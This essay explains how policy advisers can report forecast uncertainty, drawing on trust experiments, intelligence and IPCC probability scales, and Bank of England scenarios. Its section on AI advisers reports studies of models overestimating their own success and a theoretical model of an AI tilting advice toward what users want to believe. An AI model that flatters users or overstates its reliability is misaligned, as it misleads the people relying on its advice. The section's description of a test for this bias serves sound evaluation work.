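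Suppose a traffic model predicts that a new toll will cut the number of vehicles entering a city centre by 12 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 9 to 15. The interval shows the spread within the model. The software measures how far past traffic counts fell from the model's predictions, converts those differences into a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and extends the interval about two standard errors on either side of 12.

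This calculation assumes the model is right. If drivers respond to prices in a way its equations don't allow, the interval will be in the wrong place, and the calculation won't show the error. An adviser can gauge the risk of such an error by running models with different rules, or by checking how far off the model's earlier forecasts were.

The interval also leaves out the possibility that a governor cancels the toll. If no governor cancelled a toll in the years the data cover, cancellations added no scatter to the data and so did not widen the interval.

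Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the governor cancels the toll, which would leave traffic unchanged. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the model is wrong in a way that puts only half of the possible outcomes inside the interval. The chance that the actual result falls inside it is then

0.9 × (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.81

so the "95 percent" interval is really an 81 percent interval.

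Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the governor. Leaving aside doubt about the model, the variance between a 12 percent fall and no fall is 0.9 × 0.1 × 12², or about 13. The spread within the model adds 0.9 × 1.5², or about 2, and better traffic data could reduce only that smaller part.

The adviser can give the original interval on the condition that the toll starts, and separately give the probability that it does. This is clearer than widening the interval to run from 0 to 15, which would suggest that a 5 percent fall is plausible when hardly anyone expects one. Some uncertainty remains even then, because neither number accounts for certain actors and events.

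### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Advisers may leave out uncertainty because they fear that disclosing it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this fear, four online with 4,249 participants and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

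In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more trust.

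| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small differences between the figure alone and the figure with a range could be due to chance. Across all four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. In one experiment, which used migration statistics, people who disliked immigration and people who welcomed it reacted to the uncertainty in the same way.

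Some readers of the BBC website saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9 percent, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain but trusted it and the statisticians behind it just as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people.

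Older studies are less reassuring. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes one in which about a third of participants felt that discussing a range made the government seem less competent.

The verbal caveat may have done badly because it was vague rather than because it was in words. Unlike the range, it gave no idea of how far off the figure might be. The single word "estimated" had no effect on how uncertain readers thought a figure was. But readers also made little use of the range's width. In the second experiment, halving or doubling it made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Like those readers, a minister may need something to compare a range with.

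These experiments asked members of the public about present facts rather than asking policymakers about forecasts. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) came closer to the policy setting by testing national security professionals. Those given probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those given them in words. But when the professionals made their own estimates, using numbers increased overconfidence, especially among the least accurate.

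### What "unlikely" means to different readers

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the warning, had meant a probability of about 65 percent. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Some organisations now define their probability words. The table compares the US intelligence standard, the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, with the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

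| Phrase | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

An event with a 15 percent chance is "very unlikely" on the American scale but "unlikely" on the IPCC's. Many readers also don't apply the official definitions. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's phrases in 24 countries and found that people took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions.

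Even a reader who knows the scale may not learn enough from it. The lowest American band, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5 percent, which was too coarse for the health ministry's choice between drug suppliers. An adviser who has a number should give it, and add the official phrase if the organisation requires one.

### False precision and too many caveats

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised "incredible certitude", his term for policy predictions stated with more certainty than the evidence supports. In one of his examples, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of US legislation, predicted in 2010 that President Obama's health-care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, even though the result depended on how employers, insurers and patients would react to a large and complicated law.

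Manski argues that researchers get precise answers by making strong assumptions, and that stronger assumptions make those answers less credible. Two analysts with different assumptions can each give a confident number, and a policymaker who sees only the numbers can't tell why the numbers differ. Manski would rather analysts report the range that credible assumptions support, even if it is wide.

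The opposing worry is that decision-makers can't use a wide range, or will treat it as an excuse to do nothing. President Lyndon Johnson reportedly told an economist who offered him one that "ranges are for cattle". Magda Osman and colleagues, whom van der Bles and colleagues cite, argue that the drive for transparency about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good". The national security professionals' reaction to numbers fits either view, since waiting for more information can be prudent or a way to avoid deciding.

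An adviser can decide how prominently to report each uncertainty by asking whether it could change the decision. If a city toll is worthwhile whether traffic falls by 9 or 15 percent, that range can go in an appendix. The governor's power to cancel the toll belongs on the first page if it affects what the city should do now.

### The Bank of England's fan charts and scenarios

The Bank of England has changed how it presents uncertainty several times since 2025. For years its Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set British interest rates, published a fan chart, which shows a central forecast surrounded by bands that widen with time. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024. According to Aikman and Barwell (2026), he recommended retiring the fan chart, using more scenarios and putting less emphasis on the central forecast.

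*Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, October 2025) said that the Bank would keep fan charts "for now", base them on past forecast errors, and describe the balance of risks in words.

An interval based on past forecast errors has an advantage over one generated by the model, because past errors include times when the model was wrong or a leader did something unexpected. But an interval based only on past errors does not widen when a war looks more likely. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the Bank of England's fan charts were fairly well calibrated for inflation but less so for economic growth, and that another statistical method did better in some respects, especially in the tails.

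In April 2026, during a conflict in the Middle East that had driven up energy prices, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, argues in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) that scenarios alone cannot show how likely different outcomes are, and that people may wrongly treat the middle one of three as the forecast. He put energy prices in the harshest scenario at roughly the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by options markets. He wants the Bank to publish scenarios alongside a central forecast, and suggests giving the public some guidance on probabilities.

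Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, made a different complaint, that scenarios encourage each committee member to focus on a personal view and so make it harder for the committee to reach a collective one (Cyprus Mail, *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy*, 2026).

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for July 2026 brought back the central forecast, which put inflation in the third quarter of 2027 at 2.6 percent. Inflation was 2.4 percent in a "milder" scenario and 4.1 percent in an "adverse" one. The scenarios depended partly on what a few governments would do. Energy prices in the milder scenario were consistent with a working ceasefire, and those in the adverse scenario with a conflict that had no clear resolution. The economic model did not represent the leaders who would decide the course of the conflict, but the Bank could still show how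 their decisions might affect inflation.

The Bank of England warned that the scenarios were not "all-encompassing" and left out risks from AI and extreme weather. It also said inflation could exceed the adverse scenario, though it judged this less likely. By November energy prices had risen further, and the next edition of its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecast inflation of around 5 percent by mid-2027. The dates don't match exactly, but a reader who had treated 4.1 percent as the worst case would have planned for too little inflation.

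Something similar happened after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to Taylor, the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) found that global factors, including changes in energy prices after the invasion, explained much of the largest error in the Bank's inflation forecasts. Taylor thinks it is unfair to judge a forecast by information nobody had when the Bank made it. That is a reasonable defence of the forecasters, but policymakers would still have benefited from knowing which assumptions depended on one leader's decision.

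### How climate scientists and intelligence analysts separate their doubts

The IPCC's latest full assessment of the physical science, published in 2021, projects a likely sea-level rise of between 0.63 and 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. The IPCC also says it cannot rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists do not understand some ice-sheet processes well enough. It gives the higher figure low confidence and no probability.

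Planners can use the two parts of the IPCC's projection for different decisions. A car park that the city can move later might need protection only against the likely range, while a nuclear power station might need protection against 2 metres of sea-level rise. If the IPCC had merged the two parts into one wide range, planners could not have seen which part came from its models and which part came from doubt about those models.

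The US intelligence directive similarly requires analysts to separate how likely an event is from how confident they are in their judgement, and forbids putting both in the same sentence. Analysts should also explain what follows if an assumption proves wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their view. For a forecast that depends on one leader, these instructions are probably more useful than the scale of probability words, because the reader then knows when to stop relying on the forecast.

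### When the adviser is an AI system

An AI adviser also has to judge how reliable its own work is. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate.

In another experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose jobs so that the model could do about half of them, and accepting every job would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. As a result, many models accepted too many jobs. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, became more selective after failing, while others hardly changed.

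In a study of programming, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on longer tasks. The results may not apply to policy advice, and newer models have replaced the latest ones tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best AI systems give good probabilities in forecasting tournaments, but a system that can estimate the chance of an election result may still miss an error in its own long analysis. An adviser should therefore test the two abilities separately.

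Users may not notice the error either. Fourie and colleagues warn that mistakes in fluent, confident text, including invented sources and figures, are hard to detect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of AI answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Wording the explanations to match the model's own confidence reduced this overestimation.

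An AI system might also tell people what they want to hear. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) studies this with a theoretical economic model, not with measurements of real systems. In the model, the AI has more information than the person it advises, and its objective includes both accuracy and how well off that person feels. It therefore tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe.

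People who expect the tilt in an AI's answers can correct for the predictable part, but they still learn less because the answers vary less with the facts. For example, if an AI tells a mayor that the risk of cancellation is "low" whether it is 3 or 10 percent, the mayor may suspect flattery but cannot tell which figure is right. If people underestimate the tilt, they mistake it for information, and their political preferences then distort their beliefs about facts.

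In the theory, the distortion matters most when people's preferences and beliefs differ, as when a mayor wants a toll but fears the governor will cancel it. Better-informed people receive more informative advice.

Egorov and Sonin also show that varying a person's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently can reveal how much the AI responds to the facts. An adviser can run a simple version of this test by giving the AI the same evidence several times, sometimes posing as a supporter of the toll and sometimes as an opponent. If the estimated chance of cancellation differs more between supporters and opponents than between repeated runs of the same prompt, the adviser should not rely on the estimate.

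### One piece of advice, written twice

Suppose a city's transport agency wants to buy new buses with the money from a toll, and has to sign the contract before the toll starts. An adviser who only extended the trend might write:

> The toll will raise $500 million in its first year. The agency should sign the full bus contract now.

A better version is longer:

> If the toll starts on 1 July, it should raise about $500 million in its first year, with a 95 percent range of $450 million to $550 million. The governor can cancel it without a vote, in which case it would raise nothing and the agency would lose $200 million on the full contract. A break clause would add $10 million to the cost of the contract but cut that loss to $40 million. The clause is worth buying if the chance of cancellation is above about 6 percent. Forecasters put it at 10 percent, so the agency should buy the clause.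 If the governor stops defending the toll before the agency signs, the finance director should postpone signing. These figures do not cover events that nobody has listed, so the agency should keep its emergency reserve.

The better version keeps the central estimate because the agency needs it to plan a budget. It adds a numerical range, which the experiments suggest will reduce trust only slightly. The word "if" limits the estimate and the range to the situation the model describes.

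The advice then lists who could make the forecast wrong, describing them by office and legal power rather than personality. It includes no separate warning about drivers because their response would not change the choice of contract.

The size of the loss shows why a 10 percent chance of cancellation matters. An official who puts the chance at only 3 percent can use the switching point, calculated as for the ministry's drug suppliers, to see that this disagreement would reverse the recommendation. The official can then ask the forecasters for their reasons.

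The warning sign is the weakest part of the advice because a reversal like Governor Hochul's can come as a surprise. The advice therefore relies mainly on the break clause, which works without a warning, but the advice still includes what the finance director should do if the sign appears.

The final caveat is short because the adviser can't say how likely the unlisted events are or how much they would cost. It is still useful because it gives the agency a reason not to spend its reserve on buses.

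### When to give no number

An adviser should decline to give a single number when it would depend mostly on an assumption nobody can check. For example, the expected death toll of a war can depend heavily on the assumed maximum.

The same applies when reasonable methods disagree about which policy is better. Suppose one set of past cases implies a 2 percent chance that the governor will cancel the toll and another implies 15 percent, with no good reason to prefer either. The average, 8.5 percent, is above the switching point, but that figure depends on weighting the two sets equally. The adviser should report both figures and explain why they differ. An AI adviser should also withhold its estimate if it moves across the switching point when the user claims to want a different answer.

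If advisers decline to give an estimate, people will find a number elsewhere. Taylor warns that if a central bank does not state a central view, markets and commentators may supply one. A minister without an estimate may likewise rely on a guess or on the most confident person in the room.

An adviser who gives no probability can still tell decision-makers the probability at which the better choice changes and how much each mistake would cost. For the bus contract, the break clause is worth buying if the chance that the governor cancels the toll is above about 6 percent. Buying the clause wastes $10 million if the toll stays, while going without it costs an extra $150 million if the toll is cancelled.
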